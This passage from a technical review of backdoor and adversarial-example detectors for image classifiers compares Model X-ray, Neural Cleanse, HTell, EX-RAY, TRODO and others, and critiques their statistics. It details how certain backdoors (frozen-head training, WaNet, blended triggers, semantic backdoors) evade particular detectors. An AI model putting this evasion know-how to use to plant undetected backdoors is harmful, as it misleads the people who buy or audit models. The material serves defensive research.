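WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, had the opposite effect on the area score. The classes of the three images covered more of the slice than in clean models. Su and colleagues suspect that the warped training images made the network more robust, as ordinary data augmentation does. They count WaNet as detectable because its score differs from that of clean models. But their rule flags only low scores, so it would classify a WaNet model as clean. A defender could also flag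 unusually high scores, but this would cause more false alarms.

The number of target classes also matters. To study this, Su and colleagues used BadNets on CIFAR-10 and trained ten models for each arrangement of source and target classes:

| Arrangement | Entropy score | Area score | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classes to one target | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Five classes to one target | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.845 | 0.571 |
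| Two classes to one target | 0.824 | 0.967 | 0.784 | 0.006 |
| One class to one target | 0.829 | 0.862 | 0.826 | 0.081 |
| Three classes to three targets | 0.839 | 0.821 | 0.423 | 0.007 |
| Five classes to five targets | 0.638 | 0.862 | 0.284 | 0.448 |
| Ten classes to ten targets | 0.423 | 0.746 | 0.439 | 0.671 |

The entropy score does worse than guessing in the last row because it measures whether one class dominates, and there is no reason for any single class to dominate when every class is a target. Gu and colleagues planted this kind of backdoor, using a trigger that made the model read each digit as the next one up. The area score did better because the classes of the three images still lost some area. However, with only ten backdoored models, its 0.746 has a standard error of about 0.1.

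The single-source row also matters, because a realistic attacker may care about only one class, such as stop signs. Schulz and colleagues' backdoor, which used marked bags, was of this kind. For the single-source attack, both scores were clearly above chance but far from the perfect results for the ten-to-one attack.

Su and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training set, and both scores did worse when fewer images were poisoned. They note that some of the attacks themselves work less well at 1%, which explains part of the decline. But the 10% in the main experiment means 5,000 altered images on CIFAR-10, while the clean-label attack in *Narcissus* needs only about 25. In the paper's slices of models with clean-label backdoors, the target class again covers a large area, but Su and colleagues give no AUROC for these models.

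### What a wide slice samples

The triangle between the three images fills at most about 2% of such a wide window, so at most about 200 of the 10,000 points on each slice are blends of them. Many of the other points have pixel values outside the normal range.

The scores of clean models confirm that most of the picture has little to do with the three images. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, clean CIFAR-10 models had an average area score of 0.180. Any three of the ten classes would have covered 30% of the slices if all ten had equal shares, so the classes of the three images held less than their equal share even without a backdoor. The rule that leaves out very large classes may have lowered the score, however.

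Much of the evidence of a backdoor also seems to lie in the outer area. Su and colleagues compared windows with factors of 3, 5 and 8 and found that the anomalies for LF, BPP and TrojanNN appeared over a larger range. A wider window improved the entropy score, and they warn that a narrow one may not adequately show a backdoor's effects. For these attacks, the decision regions near ordinary images may look much the same with and without the backdoor.

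The inputs far from the three images also complicate the claim that the method needs only hard labels. Su and colleagues have in mind a customer who rents a model as an online service. If the service accepts only ordinary image files, the customer can't submit a pixel brighter than white. Clipping out-of-range values to the normal range would mean the slice was no longer flat, and the published thresholds might no longer apply. The customer would also have to pay for 200,000 queries, or between 50,000 and 72,000 with the smaller settings that Su and colleagues tried.

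The experiments also included slices through images with added random noise and through adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The regions became slightly more fragmented, but this barely affected the detection of backdoors, which helps a defender who can't be sure that every image is clean. These slices are also a poor test for adversarial examples, since putting one at the corner of the triangle hardly changed the picture.

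### Whether the thresholds carry over

A defender needs a threshold to judge a single suspect model. Su and colleagues derive theirs from a small set of models known to be clean or backdoored, and they give thresholds for three data sets. The fourth column of this table follows from the limits on H derived above.

| Data set | Classes | Entropy threshold | Share of the largest class at that score | Area threshold |
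|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.873 | 42–46% | 0.184 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 2.040 | 13–16% | 0.134 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.194 | 30–34% | 0.040 |

The thresholds don't transfer between data sets. In one of Su and colleagues' tests, clean CIFAR-10 models had an average entropy score of 1.081, which passes the CIFAR-10 threshold but would fail the other two. Adjusting for the number of classes isn't a simple fix, because the entropy threshold is highest for GTSRB, which has neither the most nor the fewest classes.

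Su and colleagues make the narrower claim that a threshold carries over between network designs on the same data set, and support it with plots of four designs trained on CIFAR-10. A defender with a model for a new task, such as sorting X-ray images, could compute the scores with 60 clean images, but would still have to find or train clean and backdoored models on similar data to set a threshold.

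Even on the same data set, the training method can affect a clean model's scores. The clean CIFAR-10 models with an entropy score of 1.081 were trained with a method designed for data with unequal class sizes. Their average area score was 0.180, just below the threshold of 0.184, so a typical one would count as backdoored. The comparison is imperfect because the 0.180 comes from the first version of the paper and the threshold from the published version, and the definition of the score may have changed in between. But it suggests that the gap between clean models and the threshold is small.

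To check that their results did not depend on their own training runs, Su and colleagues downloaded models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences. These models covered the same seven attacks and used one network design on three data sets. With the thresholds in the table, detection accuracy was 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 93.75% on GTSRB and 100% on CIFAR-100.

These percentages appear to come from very few models. Su and colleagues don't state the number, but 87.5% is 14 out of 16 and 93.75% is 15 out of 16. Seven backdoored models and one clean model, each tested with both scores, would produce 16 verdicts for a data set. If this was the design, the whole test involved 24 models, only three of them clean. A detector that called every model backdoored would then have matched the 87.5% result on CIFAR-10. The test is a useful check that the pattern appears in models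 from another source, but it provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

The rule for choosing the threshold may also allow false alarms. It maximises the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged models that are backdoored with the share of backdoored models that are flagged. Each setting of the main experiment has 140 backdoored and 20 clean models, so flagging every model would already give an F1 score of 0.93. A threshold chosen on such a mixture could produce far too many false alarms in a collection of mostly clean models.

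### Whether a shortcut explains the pictures

Su and colleagues cite the shortcut described in *Neural Cleanse*. They also cite a finding that images carrying a trigger tend to keep their class under added random noise, which suggests that these images lie deep inside the target region. A short path to a large region would make the target class prominent.

However, a slice through clean images may extend only slightly in the trigger's direction. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, moving 60 units in a random direction typically shifts an input only about 60/√3,072, or 1.1 units, along any other chosen direction. The white square in Neural Cleanse's traffic-sign test moves an image by about 6.9 units. This comparison is only a rough guide, because directions between photographs are not random. Still, the slices probably show a side effect of the training that created the shortcut, rather than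 the shortcut itself.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a side effect. The last part of a classifier, called the head, receives a list of features h and computes a score for each class. In the simplest case, the score for class c is

z_c = w_c·h + b_c,

where the weights w_c and the bias b_c are numbers that the model learns. A trigger changes the features from h to h + δ. For the target class t to beat another class j by a margin Δ, the model needs

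(w_t − w_j)·h + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

Training can satisfy this condition in several ways. It can make the target's weights larger, adjust some of them to match δ, or raise the target's bias. A higher bias raises the target's score for every input, with or without a trigger. Suppose the increase is 2 points. A clear photograph of a ship, on which "ship" leads the target class by 8 points, is still classified as a ship, but a meaningless input on which "ship" leads by only 1 point now goes to the target class. The model would keep its accuracy on real photographs while the target class spread over the meaningless inputs that fill most of a wide slice.

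Relabelling could have a similar effect even without a trigger. When an attacker gives 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images the target label, that class ends up with about a fifth of all labels, more than twice as many as any other class. A network may learn to fall back on the most common label when an input looks unfamiliar. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) offers some theoretical support for an effect of relabelling. It links relabelled samples near the edges of classes to an exponential expansion of the target's decision region, with only a limited loss of accuracy on clean images.

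Su and colleagues tested clean models trained on classes of very unequal size. With the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, the entropy score fell only from 1.081 to 0.987 and stayed above the threshold. This seems to be evidence against unequal labels as the explanation. However, their training method was designed to compensate for unequal classes, so ordinary training might have produced a larger effect. A better control would give 5,000 randomly chosen images the target label without adding a trigger, and train the network in the usual way. If the target class spread just as far, the slices would be detecting mislabelling rather than the backdoor.

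The Blended attack is the hardest case for the shortcut explanation, because its trigger sends images into the target class, so some path there must exist. Whatever the reason, a working backdoor can evidently leave the slices looking normal.

### Later evidence from the model's features

Yu and colleagues cite Model X-ray for the idea that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region, but they look for the enlargement among the model's internal features. Their detector, HTell, feeds lists of random numbers directly into the head and averages the probabilities that each class receives. For most network designs, it flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. HTell needs no images, but the defender needs access to the head, which a customer of an online service normally doesn't have.

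Yu and colleagues tested HTell on a much larger scale than Su and colleagues' experiments. In the main test, on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 2.11%, or about nine clean models. These results strongly support the general idea that backdoor training gives the target class an advantage on arbitrary inputs. Yu and colleagues also plotted the features for eight attacks, including Blended. Random inputs to the head received target-class scores close to those of real target images. A Blended model can therefore have this advantage in its features even when the entropy score does not detect it on slices.

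HTell had some of the same weaknesses. It caught all 48 backdoored models at 10% poisoning, but 43 of 48 at 1%. For attacks with many targets and for clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues had to replace the search for one favoured class with a comparison against the average profile of known clean models. A backdoor also does not require the enlargement. When they trained a clean model first, froze its head and planted the backdoor in the earlier layers, HTell caught only 10.7% of the CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of the GTSRB models. The backdoors still worked, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Probing an earlier layer raised detection to about 90%.

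A detector's performance evidently varies a great deal with the collection of models it is tested on, so Model X-ray's lead over the older detectors may vary too. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, which used 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, Neural Cleanse caught 47.19% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 15.09% of the clean ones, while MM-BD caught 35.1% and wrongly flagged 19.4%. On CIFAR-10 alone, MM-BD caught 31.9% and wrongly flagged 26.0%, little better than guessing, whereas Su and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.863 for it. Part of the gap may come from a stricter standard, because Yu and colleagues expected these detectors to name the right target class as well. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025), a report from the winners of a detection contest, gives MM-BD's accuracy there as about 60%.

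Yu and colleagues did not include Model X-ray among their seven comparison methods. *Lie Detector* (2025) also omits it, comparing its own detector with Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and several others on ResNet-18. The AUROC figures for Model X-ray therefore still depend on models that its creators trained themselves, using attacks and settings they chose. Some of those creators have since moved from detection to repair. In *BURN* (2025), Su, Zhang and colleagues use adversarial examples near decision boundaries to help remove a backdoor from a model.

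## Numerical measurements of distance to the boundary

Model X-ray computes a number from two-dimensional slices, but other detectors compute one without drawing anything, so they aren't limited to two dimensions. Some measure the distance from an image to a decision boundary. Others measure related properties, such as how far an image lies from familiar data or how easily a small change to it changes the classifier's output. If these tests work well, a visualisation is useful only when it provides something they don't.

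### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues assumed that an adversarial example usually has few real images of its wrong class around it. They tested this in the network's last hidden layer, which holds the list of features from which the network computes its class scores. If the network assigns image x to class t, the density at x is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ² ),

where φ(x) is the image's list of features and the sum runs over the training images of class t. With σ = 1, a training image at a feature distance of 0.5 adds 0.78 to the total, and one at a distance of 2 adds only 0.02. A low total is a sign of an attack.

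Density fails to reveal an adversarial example that lies in a hollow among the wrong class's data, because many of that class's images are close to it. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a measure of uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on the same image, each time switching off a random half of the neurons in certain layers, and calculated how much the class probabilities varied. They should vary more for an image near a boundary. Adversarial examples in a hollow far from any boundary remain the hardest to detect, since neither measure is likely to be unusual there.

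A detector that combined the two measures had an AUROC of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on photographs of house numbers, both below its result for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.722 for the fast gradient sign method to 0.954 for an iterative attack that continues well after the network's first mistake. This iterative attack lowered the density of 98.8% of images but raised the uncertainty of only 4.0%, because it pushed most images so far into the wrong region that the network's answers became more stable than before. Closeness to a boundary is therefore not a reliable sign of an attack, whether a defender measures it or looks for it on a map.

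### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can distinguish between points that have the same density. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of two points with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same density. The neighbours of one point spread out in more directions, and its estimated LID is 4.36, compared with 1.53 for the other.

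LID depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 4, or 2². In a solid block it multiplies the number by 8, or 2³. The exponent is the dimension. If F(r) is the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x, then LID is the limit of

r·F′(r)/F(r)

as r shrinks to 0. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between x and its k nearest neighbours:

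LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k)·Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ].

For three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimension is 1.4. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1, because these distances are nearly equal, as they tend to be in a high-dimensional space.

An adversarial change can alter every pixel, so it tends to move an image off the low-dimensional surface on which natural images lie. Its neighbours then come from several such surfaces and surround it in more directions. To test this, Ma and colleagues estimated the LID of each image at every layer of a network, using a batch of 100 ordinary images as possible neighbours. They trained a simple classifier on these estimates and tested it on equal numbers of ordinary, noisy and adversarial images. The AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 were:

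| Attack | Density | Uncertainty | Both | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 0.649 | 0.705 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| Iterative, stopping at the first mistake | 0.684 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| Iterative, always 50 steps | 0.987 | 0.973 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Changing only a few pixels | 0.858 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.959 |
| Searching for the smallest change | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.989 |

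LID also generalised to new attacks better than the other measures. After training only on the fast gradient method, the LID detector scored between 0.823 and 0.933 on the other four attacks. An uncertainty detector trained the same way scored 0.027 on the 50-step attack, so it almost always ranked adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. The detector had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of an attack, but the 50-step attack lowers uncertainty.

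On CIFAR-10, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) could be used to distinguish adversarial images from other images only when it was measured in the network's last few layers, not on the pixels. A planar slice through pixel space doesn't show the network features that carry this signal.

LID's success also depended on how the attacker made the images. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) repeated the analysis on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples made on a different network, and found LID ineffective on them. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who can't see inside a model may well use a substitute network.

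### Distances in many directions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 image to the decision boundary in 1,000 random orthogonal directions. They moved outwards in steps of about 0.43 in Euclidean distance, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and recorded how far they moved before the predicted class changed and which class came next. A planar slice through the same image would cover only two of these directions and their combinations.

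Many attacks stop as soon as the network misclassifies the altered image. The image then lies just across the boundary, and most random directions soon lead back to the original class. OptMargin, a harder attack designed by He et al., leaves a margin around the image by looking for one that the network still misclassifies after small shifts in 19 random directions.

On handwritten digits, no simple threshold on the smallest or median distance separated OptMargin images from clean ones. He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the whole list of distances, together with the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring classes. It made these errors on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier when they trained and tested it on the same attack:

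| Attack | Clean images flagged | Adversarial images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping just across the boundary | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| OptMargin | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 20.0% | 32.9% |

The main CIFAR-10 tests used only 100 pairs of clean and adversarial images, so the small error rates are rough estimates. A detector trained on the first attack missed 56.8% of the OptMargin images, so a defender would need to know what kind of attack to expect.

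The fast gradient sign method, the simplest of the three attacks, was the hardest to detect. Its larger changes leave the image farther from the boundary. In a small ImageNet test, the detector flagged 39% of clean images and missed 41% of those made with this method. Schulz and colleagues used the same method to make their adversarial ship, so their map showed a type of attack that measuring distances directly often misses. However, one example is not enough to show that maps work better on such images.

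A numerical score can also replace a visual judgement of how ragged a boundary is. Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, generate realistic images on the boundary between two classes. They start with one altered image on each side and repeatedly halve the gap until the two class probabilities are almost equal. They then classify evenly spaced points on the line between two such boundary images and count how often the class changes. If five points give "ship, ship, car, ship, car", the class changes three times and the score is 3/5 = 0.6. The score measures the boundary's complexity in image space without a projection, but Karimi and colleagues designed it to describe classifiers, not to detect attacks.

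The detection figures above date from 2017 and 2018. The CIFAR-10 networks that Feinman and Ma used classified only about 83% and 85% of ordinary images correctly, and most of the attacks used default settings. The figures are best read as a record of which geometric signals researchers could measure at the time, not as evidence of how well a detector would do against a current attack.

### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

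Neural Cleanse tests a whole model by looking for an unusually short path into one class. For each class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

and make the model classify x′ as t, whatever x shows. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The search keeps the total of these values as small as it can, which gives the size of the smallest trigger it can find for that class.

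The second stage is an outlier test, which *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out. Let s be the smallest of the trigger sizes and M their median. The anomaly index is

|s − M| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from M. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. Suppose that a model has five classes with trigger sizes of 12, 55, 60, 64 and 70. The median is 60, and the distances from it are 48, 5, 0, 4 and 10, with a median of 5. The smallest trigger has an index of 48/(1.4826 × 5), or about 6.5, so its class is probably the attacker's target.

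Wang and colleagues turned their inequality about triggers into a test, but the test assumes a single target class. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches for a trigger between each pair of classes to avoid this assumption. An index above 7 identified the backdoored pairs for most attacks. But with WaNet's warped images, the search found small triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs.

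*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a class with a large trigger, such as a reflection, can pass the outlier test even if the search reconstructs the trigger correctly. It also shows the opposite error, in which Neural Cleanse built a trigger that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class.

### Natural triggers in clean models

Such false alarms can come from the ordinary differences between classes. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean ImageNet model that they downloaded. When they placed a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, the model classified 78% of them as juncos, another kind of bird. The patch worked because it resembled a junco's eyes and beak, which the model had learned to associate with juncos.

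Liu and colleagues studied how common the problem is among models from TrojAI, a series of contests run by the US research agency IARPA in which entrants try to identify backdoored models. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Some of these models classified artificial road signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a trigger that turned one sign into another could be as small as an attacker's patch.

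A stricter size limit doesn't solve this. The planted polygons in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS, another detector that reconstructs triggers, search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A lower limit produced fewer false alarms but would have excluded the larger planted triggers.

EX-RAY examines what a trigger consists of as well as its size. Suppose a detector has found a patch that makes the model classify images of class V as class T. EX-RAY first looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Copying these neurons' activity from T images to V images should make the model classify the V images as T, and copying it from V images to T images should make the model classify the T images as V. EX-RAY then finds the neurons that distinguish V images with the patch from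 V images without it. If the two sets overlap strongly, EX-RAY treats the patch as natural, because it is made of the features that normally separate the classes.

On models from three TrojAI rounds, this removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms. It also increased missed backdoors by 0% to 30%, but overall accuracy still improved by 17% to 41%. In the contest itself, the combination had an AUROC of about 0.90.

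Natural triggers weaken any test based on a short path into a class, including one that uses a map, because the path can be short even if no attacker built it. Such a result is a false alarm when the question is whether the supplier sabotaged the model, but it still shows that a patch can fool the model, since an attacker could use the junco's beak without touching the training data.

### Sensitivity to attacks on another model

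Attack To Defend is based on a broader expectation, that planting a backdoor makes a model easier to fool in general. Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, measure this as the relative loss of accuracy on adversarial images:

S = (A − A′)/A,

where A is the accuracy on clean images and A′ the accuracy on altered copies. A model that falls from 90% to 27% has a score of 0.7.

The defender doesn't attack the suspect model directly, which would normally require its weights. The test has four steps:

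1. Train a separate reference model on a small set of clean images. Fares and Nandakumar used 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Create adversarial images against the reference model, increasing the permitted change until nearly all of them fool it.
3. Classify the same images with the suspect model and calculate S.
4. Flag the model if S exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.7.

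For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 clean models, 50 models for each of two attacks and 20 for each of five others, or 250 models per data set. This table compares detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of Neural Cleanse:

| Backdoor attack | Attack To Defend | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Small visible pattern | 93.0% | 74% |
| Faint pattern blended over the image | 86.6% | 66% |
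| WaNet | 100% | 70% |
| Different visible trigger in each image | 95% | 70% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 95% | 50% |
| Wave pattern with correct labels | 100% | 90% |
| Different invisible trigger in each image | 100% | 50% |

The results for blending and WaNet matter because Model X-ray has difficulty detecting both attacks. Su and colleagues suspected that WaNet's warped training images made a model more robust, but the WaNet models in this test were easier to fool than the clean ones. The two findings needn't conflict, since the area a class covers on a wide slice is a different property from the model's sensitivity to small changes.

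Fares and Nandakumar also compared the 10,000 neurons whose activity changed most when they added the trigger to an image with the 10,000 that changed most when they made the image adversarial. The two groups overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, although the size of the effect varied with the model and the attack. This supports the idea that adversarial attacks partly use the path that the backdoor created.

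Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. For CIFAR-10 models with a different visible trigger in each image, the true positive rate is 90% with no false positives. An ROC curve through that point must have an area of at least 0.90, but the reported AUROC is 0.862. The false positive rate also changes from 6.8% for the two simplest attacks to 0% for the others. It would stay the same if every attack were tested with the same threshold and the same clean models, so either the threshold or the set of clean models seems to have changed between attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't make such an adjustment.

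The attackers also altered between 5% and 50% of the training images, often far more than the 10% in Su and colleagues' main experiment. Heavier poisoning may make the extra sensitivity easier to detect.

### Blind spots away from the training data

TRODO measures how easily a model becomes confident about images that don't belong to any of its classes. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2024) argue that a backdoor distorts the decision boundary and leaves "blind spots", where the model mistakes such images for familiar ones.

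TRODO starts with clean images distorted heavily enough to destroy their meaning, or with a general collection of pictures if no clean images are available. For each image, it searches for a small change that raises the highest class probability and records the increase. The suspect model's score is the average increase. A separate clean model determines how large the changes may be and which scores count as unusual. The search requires gradients, so the defender needs the suspect model's weights.

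TRODO uses unfamiliar images partly because attackers can combine a backdoor with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to an image. This training protects ordinary images much better than unfamiliar ones, so the blind spots can remain.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested five data sets, with either a single target class or a different target for each class. Each of these ten combinations had 160 clean models and 20 models for each of eight backdoor attacks. The table gives the average accuracy over the five data sets:

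| Detector | One target | Many targets | One target, adversarial training | Many targets, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO with clean images | 90.7% | 87.5% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| TRODO without clean images | 79.4% | 79.2% | 77.0% | 78.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 23.1% | 49.4% | 17.7% |

TRODO's small drop in accuracy from one target class to many is a clear advantage over tests that look for one favoured class. Neural Cleanse's 23.1% is harder to interpret, because half of the models were clean and calling every model clean would have scored 50%. An accuracy so much lower than chance suggests that the method was applied far outside its assumptions, so TRODO's lead over it is weak evidence of how well TRODO works.

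The models from the TrojAI contests provide a better check because Mirzaei and colleagues didn't create them. TRODO's accuracy was between 77.2% and 86.2% in the first five rounds and 61.3% in a later one, where about half the models had backdoors. K-Arm, a faster successor to Neural Cleanse, was more accurate in three of the first five rounds, including the first, where it scored 91.3% and TRODO scored 86.2%. TRODO was much faster in every round, usually taking two or three minutes per model.

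The result also depends on the defender's choices. On CIFAR-10, TRODO's accuracy was 96.8% with unfamiliar images from a similar collection, but 78.7% with pictures of clothes. The defender also chooses the probability that the changes should reach on the clean model. Raising this from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 81.0%, but at 0.7 the accuracy was 87.5%. A smooth signal shouldn't produce such jumps, so some of the performance at 0.5 may be luck.

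One premise of the method also doesn't hold for every clean model. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a model with k classes to give an unfamiliar image a highest probability of about 1/k, or 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Goodfellow and colleagues' network gave most images of pure noise a highest probability above 0.5. A probability that starts high has less room to rise, so the method might miss a backdoor in a model that gives unfamiliar images such high probabilities.

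Mirzaei and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about linear models and simplified two-layer networks. It shows that sensitivity to small changes grows at least in proportion to the ratio of triggered to clean training images. The theorem doesn't cover the deep networks in the tests, but it agrees with the weaker results that Su and Yu and their colleagues found at low poisoning rates.

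### Backdoors without a trigger pattern

In a semantic backdoor, the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer to some kind of natural image unrelated to its task, without adding a pattern to the image. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model that learned to classify pictures of fruit and vegetables as horses. In this model, no short path or small pattern takes ordinary images to the target class, so there is no trigger for a search to find.

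Their defender is a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model. The authority supplies the clean training data and knows the exact training recipe. It can therefore train its own reference models, 14 clean and 14 with semantic backdoors, and check which group the company's model resembles. The buyer of a finished model usually has far less information.

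The comparison runs the two models on the same set of images. For each image, let z₁ and z₂ be the models' lists of class scores before conversion to probabilities. The difference is the cosine distance

1 − (z₁·z₂)/(‖z₁‖‖z₂‖),

which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The standard deviation of these values over all images is the distance between the models. The suspect's score is its median distance to the clean reference models, and the authority flags it above a threshold derived from the reference models. It is the numerical counterpart of drawing two models on the same decision map, but it uses the class scores and not just the colours. The median also allows for the ordinary disagreement between clean models.

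Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. With the task's own test images, J was 0.86 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, where 26 of 28 models were classified correctly. It rose to 1.00 when the authority asked for adversarial training. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, J was between 0.86 and 1.00.

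The older detectors did poorly on the same models. K-Arm's J ranged from −0.07 to 0.36, and EX-RAY's from 0.00 to 0.21 on Imagenette. Liu and colleagues had reported that EX-RAY could detect some semantic backdoors, but their examples included a trigger that mixed two people the model had been trained to recognise. Fruit is a different problem because it is unrelated to any CIFAR-10 class.

Berta and colleagues chose this distance after trying 100 combinations of image sets and formulas on similar groups of models, so the best figures may be slightly too high. The same choice gave a J of at least 0.86 on three other network designs. It was less reliable on other data, with a J of 0.50 for faces and 0.43 for dog breeds. With only 28 models, even a J of 0.86 is compatible with a true value as low as 0.58.

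A large distance also doesn't prove there is a backdoor. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that a company could trigger a false alarm by training for less time than agreed to cut costs. The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, and it can't test a service that relies on the company's private data.

In many of the poisoned models, the poisoned class attracted unrelated images in general, not only the kind that the attacker had added. This resembles how the target class spread over the wide slices in Su and colleagues' work, even though no trigger was used here. But in the clean models too, some classes attracted far more unrelated images than others.

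### What a picture adds

Of these signals, unusual behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has appeared with the widest range of backdoors. Researchers have found it using wide slices, random features, distorted images and unrelated photographs. The size of the smallest trigger is useful for fewer backdoors because the target class must stand out from the others, and natural triggers can produce the same signal. In *Attack To Defend*, sensitivity to transferred attacks worked for all seven backdoors, but the authors had trained the models themselves. All these signals require comparison with clean models.

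No single distance measure works for all adversarial images. Some attacks leave an image just across the boundary and others push it deep into the wrong region, so the same measure can rise for one attack and fall for another. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detected both kinds well, but not adversarial images generated using another network.

A picture can still help to explain a warning. A defender can't tell from a high score what caused it, whereas Schulz and colleagues used their map to find bags with the same mark in the corner. Pictures other than decision maps can do this too. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger that a person can inspect, and the patch that resembled a junco's beak was more informative than a drawing of the border between two bird classes would have been.

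Two studies come close to comparing a map with a distance on the same cases. Su and colleagues' slice scores did better on average than Neural Cleanse, but the scores were computed from the slices rather than judged by people looking at them. Machado and colleagues showed a plain map of poisoned points beside the estimated distances, but they didn't count errors or include clean points. Neither study tested whether people detect more attacks with a map than with the distance alone.

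## Scatterplots of poisoned training images

A defender who has the training data can make a simpler plot than a decision map. They train a network on the suspect data, record the features it computes for each image, usually in the last hidden layer, and plot each image as a point on a plane. The plot leaves out the decision regions, so it needs no inverse projection and can't contain the false islands that inverse projection produces. The defender hopes to see the poisoned images form a separate group among those labelled with the target class.

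### Why poisoned images may form a group

Gu and colleagues added a yellow square to images of stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained network labels both these marked stop signs and real speed-limit signs "speed limit", but based on different features. According to Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, a real speed-limit sign activates the features that the network has learned for such signs, while a marked stop sign activates the features of stop signs and of the square.

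Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, add that they expect training to amplify the trigger. The trigger alone is enough to predict the false label, so representing it strongly lowers the network's loss. Changing one pixel of an image can therefore change its features a lot.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method with five steps:

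1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training image through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort these lists by label and reduce each one to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every image to the nearer one.
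5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits every class in two, including the clean ones. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide. The quickest is to compare sizes, since a poisoned cluster should be small and a clean class should split more evenly. Another is the silhouette score. If an image's average distance is a to its own cluster and b to the other one, its score is

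(b − a)/max(a, b),

and the class gets the average over its images. With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. A score near 0 means that the two clusters hardly differ. The slowest way is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and let it classify the removed images. If it gives most of them some other class, their labels were probably false.

The check that worked best was to retrain the classifier without a cluster and then use it to classify the removed examples. Chen and colleagues divided the number of these examples that kept their label by the number that went to the most common other class. Over ten classes of images and text, this ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Cluster size and silhouette score were less reliable. In a poisoned class of warning signs, the smaller cluster held 29% of the images, but two clean digit classes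 also split 30 to 70. The warning signs had a silhouette score of 0.09 with and without the poison.

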